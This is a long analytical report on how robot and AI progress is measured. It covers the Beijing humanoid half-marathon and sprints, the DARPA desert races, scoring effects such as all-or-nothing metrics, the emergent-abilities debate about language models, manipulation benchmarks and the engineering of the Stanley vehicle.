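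A stronger field in 2025 would have had the opposite effect. Unitree, AgiBot, EngineAI and Galbot, four of China's leading robot firms, did not take part in that year's race, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025). If one of them had finished in two hours, the 2026 result would have been only about four years early. Nobody knows whether any could have, since a robot that runs fast for a minute may overheat or break long before 21 km. Five of the six teams that finished replaced their robot at least once during the race.

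### What happened between the two races

Results from the intervening year divide what the public saw as a single leap, from 2:40:42 to 50:26, into smaller gains. In August 2025 an H1 averaged 3.80 m/s over 1,500 m. If that run counts as part of the same series, speed rose by a factor of 1.7 between April and August 2025 and by a factor of 1.8 between August 2025 and April 2026. Each rise came about 6 years earlier than the exponential trend from Cassie predicts, too little to count as a moderate discontinuity. On the linear trend, the first rise came about 9 years early and the second about 18.

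A robot can run 1,500 m before heat or an empty battery slows it down, so the August result probably overstates how fast any humanoid could then have run a half-marathon. But according to Huanqiu's *春晚扭秧歌机器人在机器人运动会上夺得1500米冠军* (2025), H1's operator said Unitree had not modified the robot for the Games, and the company's founder, Wang Xingxing, said it had run faster in earlier tests, so some of the later improvement in public results had already happened in private.

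The change looks even smoother in Unitree's own claims. H1's top speed rose from 3.3 m/s in 2023 to 5 m/s in August 2025 and 10 m/s in April 2026. The third figure came about 3 years earlier than an exponential trend through the first two would predict, and about 5 years earlier than a linear trend would. Unitree sells these robots and measured the speeds itself, and the H1 of 2026 may have differed considerably from the H1 of 2023. Even so, anyone who followed the company's announcements had reason to expect a fast race. By 13 April 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026), Unitree had claimed the peak of 10 m/s and more than 70 teams had taken part in a full-distance rehearsal. In the qualifying round three days before the race, H1 covered 1.9 km in 4:13, according to the Hangzhou government's *Unitree's humanoid robot breaks human 1,500-meter world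 record* (2026). At that pace, a robot would finish a half-marathon in about 47 minutes.

Comparing one maker's results in both years gives another way to divide the gain. X-Humanoid entered Tiangong Ultra again in 2026 and finished in about 1 hour 15 minutes, according to Colombia One's *Born to Break Records*, which made it 2.1 times as fast as the year before. Lightning was about 1.5 times as fast as Tiangong Ultra in 2026, and multiplying the two factors gives the whole gain of 3.2. If Honor had not entered and Tiangong Ultra had been the fastest robot, the 2026 result would have been about 8 years ahead of the exponential trend.

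An existing competitor also made most of this gain, and the rest came from a newcomer, Honor. iRunFar (2026) reports that Honor had been making humanoid robots for only a year. When Tiangong Ultra won the first race, Honor had no running record for a forecaster to extrapolate. Robots of the same model as Honor's winner, Lightning, also finished second and third, in about 51 and 53 minutes, so its win wasn't a single lucky run. In 2025, the winner was far ahead of a field in which most robots broke down.

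### The 100 metres

*Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025) reports that Tiangong Ultra won the 2025 sprint final with a time of 21.50 seconds, ahead of two remotely controlled H1s at 22.08 and 24.53 seconds. Huanqiu's *人形机器人,更快更高更强* explains that officials had multiplied Tiangong Ultra's time by 0.8, a bonus for running without remote control. Its clock time was therefore about 26.9 seconds, which fits Oitzman's report that the winner physically finished third. The usual account, that the winning time fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 seconds in 2026, uses the adjusted time for 2025.

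At 26.9 seconds, Tiangong Ultra was slower than Cassie had been three years earlier. The 2025 baseline therefore has a large effect on the estimated size of the 2026 gain:

| 2025 result that sets the earlier trend | Time | Years early, exponential trend | Years early, linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, weighted | 21.50 s | 20 | 36 |
| Tiangong Ultra, on the clock | about 26.9 s | undefined, since speed had fallen | undefined |
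| H1 in the final | 22.08 s | 26 | 46 |
| H1 in the semi-finals | about 20 s | 12 | 21 |

The semi-final time was the fastest at those Games, so it is the best choice for a series of the fastest runs by any humanoid. It gives a moderate discontinuity on either trend, and on the exponential trend the discontinuity is about the same size as the half-marathon's. However, this result rests on only two earlier points, and Cassie's record required it to start from standing and return to standing without falling, which the later sprinters didn't have to do. Alan Fern, an Oregon State computer scientist who helped train Cassie, said that starting and stopping were harder than the running.

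In August 2026, most of the robot sprinters couldn't stop after the finish. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes the champion and several others crashing into a padded barrier. Sparks flew from some of the machines, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. Their times would have been slower if the race had required a controlled stop, though nobody measured by how much.

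The gain also came in several stages. X-Humanoid's robots recorded times of 9.39 seconds on 22 August, 8.86 on 25 August and 8.64 on 26 August. Their average speed rose by almost 9% in four days, which is more than the average yearly gain between Cassie's record and the 2025 semi-final.

### How far to trust the times

The organisers timed the races themselves. In the half-marathon, according to the Beijing government, they used electronic chips on the robots, pressure-sensitive mats along the course, and a judge in a golf cart behind each robot. *跑得真快!”50分26秒,“闪电”夺冠!* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robots started 30 seconds apart and that 50:26 is Lightning's own time from start to finish. For the sprint, *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19* (Carveth) points out that no independent body confirmed the time and that the federation in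 charge grew out of the event itself. These doubts matter for comparisons with human records, where a fraction of a second can decide the outcome, but much less for the yearly gain, because only an enormous timing error could make an ordinary improvement look threefold.

People helped even the robots that steered themselves. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that Lightning hit a barricade during the race, fell, and stayed down until its handlers stood it up. The course was mapped in advance, and support crews followed the robots. The rules allowed people to intervene with self-steering robots in only four defined situations (Li, 2026). These robots were still much more autonomous than those in the 2025 race, where the winner followed a person and operators with joysticks ran beside most of its rivals.

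Lightning also provides a rare comparison between autonomy and remote control on the same course. A remotely controlled Lightning finished in 48:19, according to Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). The self-steering one took only about 4% longer, so by 2026 steering itself along a known road evidently slowed a good robot very little. In the 2025 sprint final, the autonomous Tiangong Ultra took about 22% longer than the first H1, but those were different machines, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy.

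The fastest robots were also built for running and little else. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that the leading half-marathon machines had huge hip and knee motors, a lean upper body, small arms and very light shins and feet. A light lower leg loses less energy each time the foot hits the ground. Scott Walter, who assesses robotics companies for the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the makers of the record-breaking robots had removed joints from the arms, hips and ankles and left off the hands. He called the sprinters "barely humanoid" and said they could only accelerate in a straight line. But Tiangong Ultras also won the 400 m and 1,500 m, which have bends, so at least some robots of that model could turn.

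Part of the gain over 1,500 m between 2025 and 2026 came from a change in the kind of robot competing. The H1 that won in 2025 was an ordinary production robot, according to its operator, whereas the 2026 winner was a stripped-down racing machine. Specialisation affects the half-marathon comparison less, because X-Humanoid had already tailored Tiangong Ultra to the race in 2025.

### What the races show about useful work

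Robotics researchers mostly accepted that the machines had improved, but disagreed about how much that mattered. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, called the 2026 half-marathon "a stupid publicity stunt" in Scientific American. He argues that people judge robots as they judge each other. Someone who can run a half-marathon must have good balance, eyesight and stamina, and can use them for other things, but we can't infer the same about a robot from its performance on one task. Brooks would have been impressed by a robot that ran safely through a crowd, but he thinks none can do that yet.

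Fern agreed that the race involved no scientific advance. Lightning probably learned to run as Cassie did, by training in a simulator, and he attributed the improvement to ordinary engineering and investment. But he said that following a known route does count as autonomy for that task, much as keeping in lane did for early self-driving cars. A more interesting test would have a robot get through an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone, and no robot in the Beijing race attempted anything like that.

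Ding considered the gain a real mechanical achievement. Motors could already power a short run but overheated over long distances, and Honor's liquid cooling dealt with that. He concluded that hardware no longer limits these machines and that engineers can now concentrate on software. That seems right for running on a road but too broad for humanoids in general. Walter, who regards locomotion as mostly solved, says a dexterous and robust hand still doesn't exist, and a robot needs hands for most paid work. His employer invests in robotics companies, which if anything gives him a reason to downplay such problems.

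Jonathan Hurst, who led Cassie's development and co-founded Agility Robotics, was the most positive of the group about the half-marathon. He saw it as a sign that the field had become large enough for the hard work to begin. His own company has spent much of the past two years getting one humanoid, Digit, to operate safely in a warehouse. After the August sprints, he said in an Associated Press story published by ABC News that the real measure of progress would be autonomous work for hours at a time in warehouses and factories. Zhenyu Gan of Syracuse University takes a similar view in Munoz's *A Robot Broke the Half-Marathon World Record. What Comes Next?* (2026). He expects humanoids to find well-defined, repeatable jobs, such as inspection and logistics, over the next decade, and thinks that everyday settings will require significant advances in perception and adaptability.

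Figures for such work are scarce. Jiao Jichao, a vice-president of the robot maker UBTech, said in a 2025 People's Daily article republished by Huanqiu that the company had put more than 100 humanoids into factories for training, where they worked at 30% to 40% of human efficiency. This is the company's own claim, and it doesn't specify which tasks the robots did or how often people had to help. One practical contest at the August 2026 Games gave robots 30 minutes to unplug charging connectors, charge three vehicles and put the connectors back. Neither figure has an earlier value on the same task, so the running results can't yet be compared with a trend in useful work.

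## How do competitions and benchmarks measure gains, and when do they exaggerate them?

A race result or test score can change much more than the robot's ability does if only complete success counts, if more competitors enter, if the organisers change the rules or the course, or if a long time passes between results. The published results of the desert races and the Beijing half-marathon are detailed enough to estimate roughly how much each effect contributed.

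### Scores that count only complete success

Finishing a race is an all-or-nothing score, because a vehicle that stops a mile short counts the same as one that never starts. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to fail on every mile, and any failure ends its run. If m is the mean distance between failures, the chance of completing L miles is:

chance of finishing = exp(−L ÷ m)

The table applies this formula to a 132-mile course and a field of 23 equally reliable vehicles.

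| Mean miles between failures | Chance that a given vehicle finishes | Chance that at least one of 23 finishes | Expected finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 40 | 4% | 58% | 0.8 |
| 80 | 19% | 99% | 4.4 |
| 160 | 44% | almost 100% | 10 |

Reliability doubles from each row to the next, but the chance that at least one vehicle finishes rises from 3% to 99% in only two doublings. Spectators would see a series of competitions with no finishers and then one with several, even if the vehicles had improved at a constant rate.

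In the 2005 desert race, 5 of 23 vehicles finished, so the formula gives an m of about 86 miles. No vehicle finished in 2004, so m must be estimated from the best distance instead. Among n equally reliable vehicles, the expected best distance is m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). For the 15 vehicles that DARPA approved, the sum in brackets is about 3.3, so a best distance of 7.4 miles implies that m was about 2.2 miles. A second method gives nearly the same answer. The 13 vehicles that started all failed after covering roughly 30 miles in total, or about 2.3 miles per failure.

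Reliability therefore rose about fortyfold in 19 months. All-or-nothing scoring made the change look even greater, because a vehicle averaging 2.2 miles between failures had practically no chance of finishing. But the scoring explains only part of the step, since a fortyfold improvement is large on any scale. The best distance rose only 18-fold, which understates the gain because the course ended at 132 miles. On a longer course, the best of 23 vehicles averaging 86 miles between failures could have expected to cover about 320 miles.

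These estimates assume that every mile was equally hard, that all the vehicles in a race were equally reliable, and that the two courses were comparable, none of which is quite true. The four best vehicles of 2004 all stopped on the same mountain climb. With an m of 86 miles for every vehicle, the 18 that failed in 2005 should have averaged about 50 miles. They averaged only about 24, so the field must have mixed very reliable vehicles with unreliable ones. The whole field drove 1,100 miles with 18 failures, which gives an m of about 61 miles, a rise of about 27-fold since 2004.

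DARPA was also more selective in 2005, when 23 teams completed the qualifying course. Only eight had completed it in 2004, yet DARPA approved 15 vehicles. Counting only the four best vehicles of 2004, which averaged 6.3 miles, is a generous correction for this difference, and the average distance still rises tenfold.

### Larger fields

The winning performance tends to be better in a larger field, even if the typical entrant is no better. If performances follow a bell curve, the expected best of 20 equally capable entrants is 1.87 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of 100 is 2.51 above it. Increasing a race from 20 entrants to 100 therefore raises the expected winning performance by about 0.6 standard deviations.

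The Beijing half-marathon grew by about that much, from around 20 teams in 2025 to over 100 in 2026, according to CGTN (2026). If the standard deviation of the robots' speeds was 20% of their average speed, the larger field would make the expected winner about 9% faster. The actual 2026 winner was more than three times as fast as the 2025 winner. Field size alone could explain that only if the standard deviation were about 7.5 metres per second, which is more than the 2026 winner's speed.

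The calculation also treats the entrants as independent. But Honor robots of the same model took the first three places, so the 100 teams provided fewer than 100 independent chances of a fast time. The effect was also small in the desert races, where an increase from 13 starters to 23 raises the expected best distance by only about 17%.

Repeated attempts by one team have the same effect as a larger field of competitors. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework. In the team's own evaluations, the system averaged 0.613 out of 1. Taking the best result for each task from all past evaluations raised the average to 0.738, and taking the best for each starting arrangement of each task raised it to 0.891. The paper presents these higher figures as an optimistic upper bound.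 A company that publishes a video of its best attempt makes a similar selection, but viewers usually can't tell how many attempts it made.

### Changed rules and courses

According to CGTN, the organisers of the 2026 half-marathon multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2 and left those of autonomous robots unchanged. This raised the fastest remotely controlled time from 48:19 to 57:59, behind the autonomous winner's 50:26. The autonomous robot would have won with any multiplier above about 1.04. With the multiplier at 1.2, the remotely controlled robot would have needed to finish in about 42 minutes to win.

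If the organisers stopped weighting times in 2027 and both robots repeated their runs exactly, the winning time would improve by 4% without any progress. The weighted time of 57:59 also shouldn't appear in a record of speed. It is slower than the human world record of 57:20 that CGTN gives, but the robot actually finished nine minutes faster than that record.

Weighting can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. In the 100 metres, the winning speed rose 2.5-fold from 2025 to 2026 based on the weighted time for 2025, but 3.1-fold based on the unweighted time.

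Course changes are harder to correct for, because nobody ran the same machine on both courses. The estimate that Sandstorm might have covered 12 to 22 miles under easier conditions in 2004 depends on guesses about where it would have stopped next. Simulated tests make this correction easier, because a team can run an old program on new tasks.

### Long gaps between results

Long gaps between results make jumps in performance look larger, and all-or-nothing scoring adds to the effect. If the reliability of the desert vehicles rose fortyfold between the races at a constant percentage rate, it doubled about every three and a half months. The mean distance between failures would then have reached 20 miles around February 2005 and 80 miles in September. If DARPA had held a race every month, the chance that anyone finished would still have risen from 3% to 99% within about seven months. More frequent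 races would have replaced one huge surprise with a few smaller ones and shown the distances growing beforehand. Reliability may not have grown that steadily, though, since teams often improve in bursts before a deadline.

### The same argument about language models

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models, the AI programs that produce text. Some reported that larger models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

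The arithmetic is the same as for the desert races, with symbols in place of miles. Suppose a model gets each symbol of a ten-symbol answer right with probability p, and must get all ten right to pass. Its chance of passing is p¹⁰. As p rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the pass rate rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a case in which an underlying score rises gradually with the logarithm of a model's size, but the benchmark reports only whether the score is above a pass mark, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size. A benchmark with many tasks of varying difficulty spreads such jumps out more than a race with one finish line, because different tasks become solvable at different times.

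Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they also accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. Later work has tried to find some:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through their training on two multiple-choice exams. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability a model gave to the right answer and the squared error of its predicted probabilities. All three showed a marked improvement only after the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level.
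- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, starting from different random values, and scored each by its largest error on any one symbol. That metric is continuous, yet the results still fell into separate clusters.
- *Evidence of Phase Transitions* found that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training.

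*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for leaps. In its example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The statistic divides the total gain of 85 points by the median step of 10. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as a leap, although the last step alone is 70 points. The survey adds that results on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation, still jump when researchers change the metric.

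The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a harsh metric is enough to produce a leap, and their critics showed that some sharp changes remain under gentler ones. The first reply in the list probably does the least damage to Schaeffer's case, because it found a point where improvement begins, which is more like an acceleration than a single step. The second matters more for forecasting. If two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can end in different clusters, a forecaster can only estimate the probability that the next run will succeed.

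The argument also applies to robots when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. But the half-marathon gain can't be an illusion of this kind, because time is a continuous metric. The desert vehicles also became at least ten times as reliable by every estimate above. Users often need a robot to complete the whole task, too. A taxi passenger gets little benefit from 95% of a ride, so a sudden rise in the share of completed trips can be a real jump in usefulness even if the failure rate fell smoothly.

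### Benchmarks for manipulation

Tests in which robots handle objects often report both an all-or-nothing score and a partial-credit score for the same attempts, so readers can compare the two directly. The BEHAVIOR Challenge uses a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, and its tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A robot scores 1 if it meets every condition of a task, and otherwise the fraction of conditions it has met (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). RoboChallenge and RoboDojo award points for completing stages of a task.

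Each result in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded completely, followed by a partial-credit score out of 100. The RoboChallenge row covers its Table30 benchmark and includes only entries that use one model for many tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Trials per task | First best result | Later high result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR, simulated | 50, then 100 | 10, then 20 | 12.4%; 26.0 (2025) | 48.2%; 68.3 (2026) |
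| RoboChallenge, real | 30 | 10 | 17.7%; 31.3 (October 2025) | 45%; 59.8 (June 2026) |
| RoboDojo, simulated | 42 | usually 150 | 8.8%; 13.1 (July 2026) | 68.9%; 74.2 (October 2026) |
| RoboDojo, real | 18 | 10 | 12.8%; 22.9 (July 2026) | — |

The BEHAVIOR results are the official winners' results, as He and colleagues report them. The first RoboChallenge result comes from *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), and the later one from the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). The first RoboDojo results come from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the later ones from *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

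On the three benchmarks with two results, complete success rose by factors of 3.9, 2.5 and 7.8, and partial credit by factors of 2.6, 1.9 and 5.7. All-or-nothing scoring made the relative gain look about a third to a half larger, but the gain was large on either score. In percentage points, partial credit rose slightly more than complete success on all three, so the ratios differ mainly because complete success started from a lower base.

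### What partial credit measures

Giving partial credit can reveal progress that success rates don't show. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, tested several robot foundation models on a humanoid. These models are large neural networks that turn images and instructions into movements. None of the models tested completed any of the five tasks, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, a difference that a forecaster would miss by looking only at success rates.

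A robot can earn a high partial score while almost never completing the whole task. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a group from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports its system's results for each BEHAVIOR task. When storing food, the robot met 84% of the conditions on average but completed the task only once in ten attempts. When assembling gift baskets, it averaged 65% and never completed the task.

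Points also depend on how the designers divide up a task. In RoboChallenge's example of opening a drawer, a robot earns 2 of the 10 points for reaching the drawer and 3 for turning its gripper towards the handle, so it can earn half the points without moving the drawer. By contrast, Larchenko and colleagues point out that in tasks such as attaching a camera to a tripod, BEHAVIOR's conditions give no credit for a part that is almost attached. Partial credit on such tasks is a set of smaller all-or-nothing scores, so it can jump for the same reason a single all-or-nothing score can.

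### How comparable the BEHAVIOR results are

Between 2025 and 2026, the organisers of BEHAVIOR doubled the number of tasks and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025, ran their new model on the 50 tasks from that year. Their score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 despite the shorter limit, a much smaller gain than the difference between the 2025 and 2026 winning scores.

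Most of the rise in the winning score therefore came from other teams. In their own evaluation, He and colleagues scored 0.588 on the old tasks and 0.639 on the new ones, so the new tasks were somewhat easier for their system. But their score on the old tasks was still more than double the 2025 winner's. The change of tasks explains little of that gain, and the shorter time limit would, if anything, have reduced it.

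The 2025 winning score also understated what was possible soon afterwards. The runner-up scored 0.251 on the hidden test, but *Openpi Comet* (2025), the team's December report, gives 0.345 on the validation tasks. If 0.345 is the better starting point, the best score roughly doubled by the 2026 contest instead of rising by a factor of 2.6.

Small details of a test can greatly affect scores when each task has only ten trials. Larchenko and colleagues' score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 to 0. In seven of the ten 2026 trials, the tray of bacon was about 41 cm lower in the fridge than in their training demonstrations. The other three trials also failed, so the tray's position may not fully explain the drop.

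Scores that teams calculate themselves on public trials can also be too high. The Shanghai group's complete system scored 0.641 on the public set but 0.498 on the organisers' hidden set. The group attributes the drop to a memory limit that forced it to use a much smaller coordinating model. But its simpler system, which had no coordinating model, also dropped, from 0.604 to 0.495. If the group submitted the same version of the simpler system it tested in public, the smaller coordinating model was probably not the main cause. The system from He and colleagues scored about the same on both sets, with 0.613 on the public set and 0.615 on the hidden one.

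### People who run the tests

On real robots, the person who sets up a trial can influence its result. Yakefu and colleagues report that the success rate for the same model, task and objects could change from 0% to 100% between tests. They compared three kinds of tester: people who had collected the training data, people who had just read the instructions, and developers who wanted the model to do well. The developers got better results because they learned where to place the objects, an effect the researchers call a "sweet spot". The RoboChallenge benchmark now shows testers a reference image over the live camera image, so every model starts from nearly the same arrangement.

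*RoboArena* (2025) deals with the problem by comparing two models under matching conditions. Its evaluators choose their own tasks and places, run two anonymous models one after the other and say which did better. The project ranked seven models from more than 600 such comparisons. RoboColosseum extended the method to several types of robot and eight systems, including three language models, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking stabilized after about 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons, or 400 to 500 if they chose the most informative pairs.

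A ranking shows which model is better, but it doesn't measure progress over time unless older models stay in the competition. If every model improved equally in a year, the order would stay the same. The order also depends on the robot. RoboColosseum found that its rankings for different types of robot had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

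### A benchmark that rose from 9% to 69% in four months

The most sudden gain in the table was on RoboDojo's simulated tests. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that the best of 30 robot foundation models had a success rate of 8.8%, compared with 76% for experts who controlled the simulated robot remotely. By the end of October, the leading entry had reached 68.9%. Gao and colleagues list other entries at 31%, 39%, 50% and 56%. An annual contest would have missed these intermediate results and shown a single leap.

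Part of the gain came from a new kind of competitor, a general-purpose language model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a 22.5% success rate without any robot training. According to *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), this was higher than every trained robot model then listed. In that setup, it gave the robot one movement target at a time. When Gao and colleagues connected the same model to better tools for finding objects and planning movements, its success rate rose to 69.9%. With about a page of written advice on most of the tasks, it reached 85%.

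GPT-6 Astra's score tripled without any change to the model. The gain was real because the complete system had improved, so a fair comparison has to cover the model and its tools together. Gao and colleagues ran these tests themselves and used fewer trials than the official procedure requires.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate gains by leaving computing time out of the time limit. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the simulation pauses while the language model runs, so the limit applies only to the robot's movements. When Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra for 14 difficult tasks in the challenge, a typical attempt took about 38 minutes, roughly 17 times longer than real time. Astra scored 0.639 on those tasks, against 0.108 for the team's robot model. But the team had picked most of the tasks because Astra did better on them in the team's own trials, which tends to inflate the difference. Across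 all 100 tasks, adding Astra raised the submitted score only from 0.392 to 0.446, partly because the submission included only 106 of the 140 planned Astra attempts.

### Scores close to the maximum

A benchmark can make progress look smaller than it is when it is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks, is saturated. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% over 2,000 attempts, or about 20 failures. A system that failed half as often would score only half a percentage point higher, little more than chance variation between runs could produce.

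A robot can score near 100% on a set of tasks and still fail on harder versions of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven features of the tasks, such as the lighting and the wording of instructions, to create 10,030 variations, and MachEmbodied-U0 scored 82.5% on them without further training. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with over 90% on the original benchmark fell to 0.0% when the researchers changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Some models still made grasping movements after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, which suggests they had memorised the movements. A year later, Gao and colleagues' system scored 78.3% on LIBERO-PRO without task-specific advice and 96.7% with it.

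RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, is nearly saturated too. The Shanghai group's action model succeeded in 94.0% of attempts there, against 79.8% for π0.5, a widely used robot foundation model. On 12 real tabletop tasks, the same two designs, each trained separately for every task, succeeded in 57.9% and 26.7% of attempts. The Shanghai model led by 14 percentage points in simulation and 31 in reality, but its ratio of successes to failures was about four times that of π0.5 in both settings. The tasks differed, so the close match may be a coincidence, but this ratio is less compressed near 0% and 100% than a percentage is.

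### Simulated and real results

Few studies test the same systems in simulation and on real robots. RoboDojo, by Chen and colleagues, reports scores in both settings for ten robot foundation models. The rank correlation between the models' simulated and real partial-credit scores is about 0.58. π0.5 was the best of the ten in both settings, but InternVLA-A1 was eighth in simulation and second on real robots. The correlation is imprecise because it covers only ten models, each with only 10 trials per real task.

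Gao and colleagues also tested their system on real two-armed robots, where it succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts (84%) at nine tasks. That rate is close to its best simulated result on RoboDojo, but the tasks were different, and the real robots didn't yet have all the tools for finding and measuring objects.

*Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark that includes time requirements, compared six language models that can interpret images. Four scored at most 2.3% in simulation and zero on a real robot arm. Only GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed any real task within its requirements. Both solved one of the six real tasks in all ten attempts, but too slowly every time. The researchers describe the comparison as a pilot that doesn't show how to convert a simulated score into a real one.

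## Which engineering changes produce sudden gains?

Scoring rules and course changes account for part of the gains in the desert races and the Beijing half-marathon, and changes to the machines account for the rest. Engineers can measure the contribution of one change by removing it and repeating the test, which is called an ablation. More often, a team changes many things at once and can only compare results before and after.

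### Learned perception and field testing

Before both desert races, DARPA told competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically get through the course. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains that Stanford's team therefore treated the race as a software problem. Two of the main difficulties were false detections of obstacles and road beyond the range of the lasers.

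Stanley had five laser range finders on its roof, tilted downwards at slightly different angles. Each scan measured the distance to 181 points ahead, and as the car moved, the scans built up a three-dimensional map. The software divided the map into a grid and marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 cm. This worked only if the software knew how far the car was tilting at each moment. An error of half a degree in the tilt changes the measured height of a point 30 metres ahead by about 26 cm, so the software could mark flat ground as an obstacle. The rule marked 12.6% of the drivable ground in the team's test data as obstacles, and a large enough false obstacle could force the car off the road.

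A positioning system accurate enough to avoid these errors would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team noticed that the height errors grew with the time between two readings, so it chose a cheaper fix and changed the software to allow for a larger error when the readings were further apart. To tune the settings, a person drove over clear ground while the software recorded the strip under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles.

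Together, the two changes cut the share of drivable ground marked as an obstacle from 12.6% to 0.002%, a 6,300-fold reduction. The share of off-road ground marked as an obstacle fell only from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the software hadn't become less sensitive overall.

The lasers' range was a separate problem. They could detect obstacles about 22 metres away, which was enough to avoid them at up to 25 mph, but the team estimated from the 2004 course that Stanley would need to reach 35 mph. It added a colour camera and used the laser readings to teach it what road looked like:

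1. The software picked out a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the laser map showed to be drivable.
2. It located the same patch in the camera image and recorded the colours of the pixels there.
3. It marked other pixels of similar colour as drivable if they connected to the patch, often out to 70 metres.
4. It updated its record of road colours with each new image. At the qualifying event, it adjusted from pavement to grass in less than a second.

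Because colour can change on flat ground, the team let the camera control only Stanley's speed. If the software didn't detect 40 metres of clear road, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers.

From the race data, Thrun and colleagues roughly estimate that without the camera, Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes instead of just under 6 hours 54 minutes, possibly behind Sandstorm. Stanley may therefore have won because of the camera, even though it saved only about 11 minutes.

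Testing had a much larger effect on whether the car finished. The team tracked the mean distance between catastrophic failures, counting a failure whenever the person in the driver's seat had to take over. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. Stanley then drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure, including one 200-mile run. A car averaging less than about 140 miles between failures would have had under a 5% chance of doing that. Reliability on the test routes had therefore probably risen more than a hundredfold in about nine months.

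Because testing began early, the team had time to find and fix faults. Stanley recorded all its data, which engineers could replay through new software to check whether a fault was gone. They also left out parts they didn't trust. A radar with a range of 200 metres performed well in the desert, but its software driver kept causing trouble at the qualifying event, so the team raced without it.

Some faults remained after all this testing. The laser data stalled 17 times during the race, and four of those times Stanley swerved sharply around phantom obstacles. Once it drove onto the bank beside the road, which happened to be drivable. The winning car was far more reliable than any car in 2004, but it also had some luck.

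Much of the groundwork was public before the race. Thrun and colleagues cite research from as early as 1991 on finding roads in camera images, and DARPA pointed to software as the obstacle in its announcement. The failure distances would have been the most useful evidence for a forecaster, but Thrun and colleagues did not publish them until 2006, after the race.

### Practising in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error towards a numerical reward. A real robot can practise only in real time and may break when it falls, so engineers often train the controller in a simulator and then run it on the physical machine. This is simulation-to-real transfer, and for a running or flying robot it usually works like this:

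1. Engineers build a simulated version of the robot and run thousands of copies at once.
2. A neural network receives each copy's sensor readings and returns commands for its motors.
3. The simulator scores the result. A legged robot might earn points for moving at the requested speed and lose them for falling. A racing drone might earn points for progress towards the next gate and lose them for crashing.
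4. The training program adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely.
5. Engineers vary the robot's mass, the friction of the ground, the strength of the motors and the delay in the sensors from copy to copy. They then load the trained network onto the real robot, whose properties will ideally fall somewhere within those ranges.

The last step, randomisation, matters because no simulator matches reality exactly. A network trained on only one simulated robot may exploit details that the real one doesn't share. But if the ranges are too wide, the network may learn a slow, cautious way of moving that works everywhere.

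A simulator running 4,000 copies of a robot at normal speed provides more than five months of practice every hour. Observers don't see the falls that happen in simulation, so a robot can appear to acquire a skill suddenly even if its network improved steadily during training.

Simulation alone doesn't explain the leap in the Beijing half-marathon. Cassie learned to run in a simulator before its 5 km run in 2021, and Fern thought Lightning had probably learned the same way. If both did, Lightning must have been so much faster mostly because of something else, such as better hardware or more careful training.

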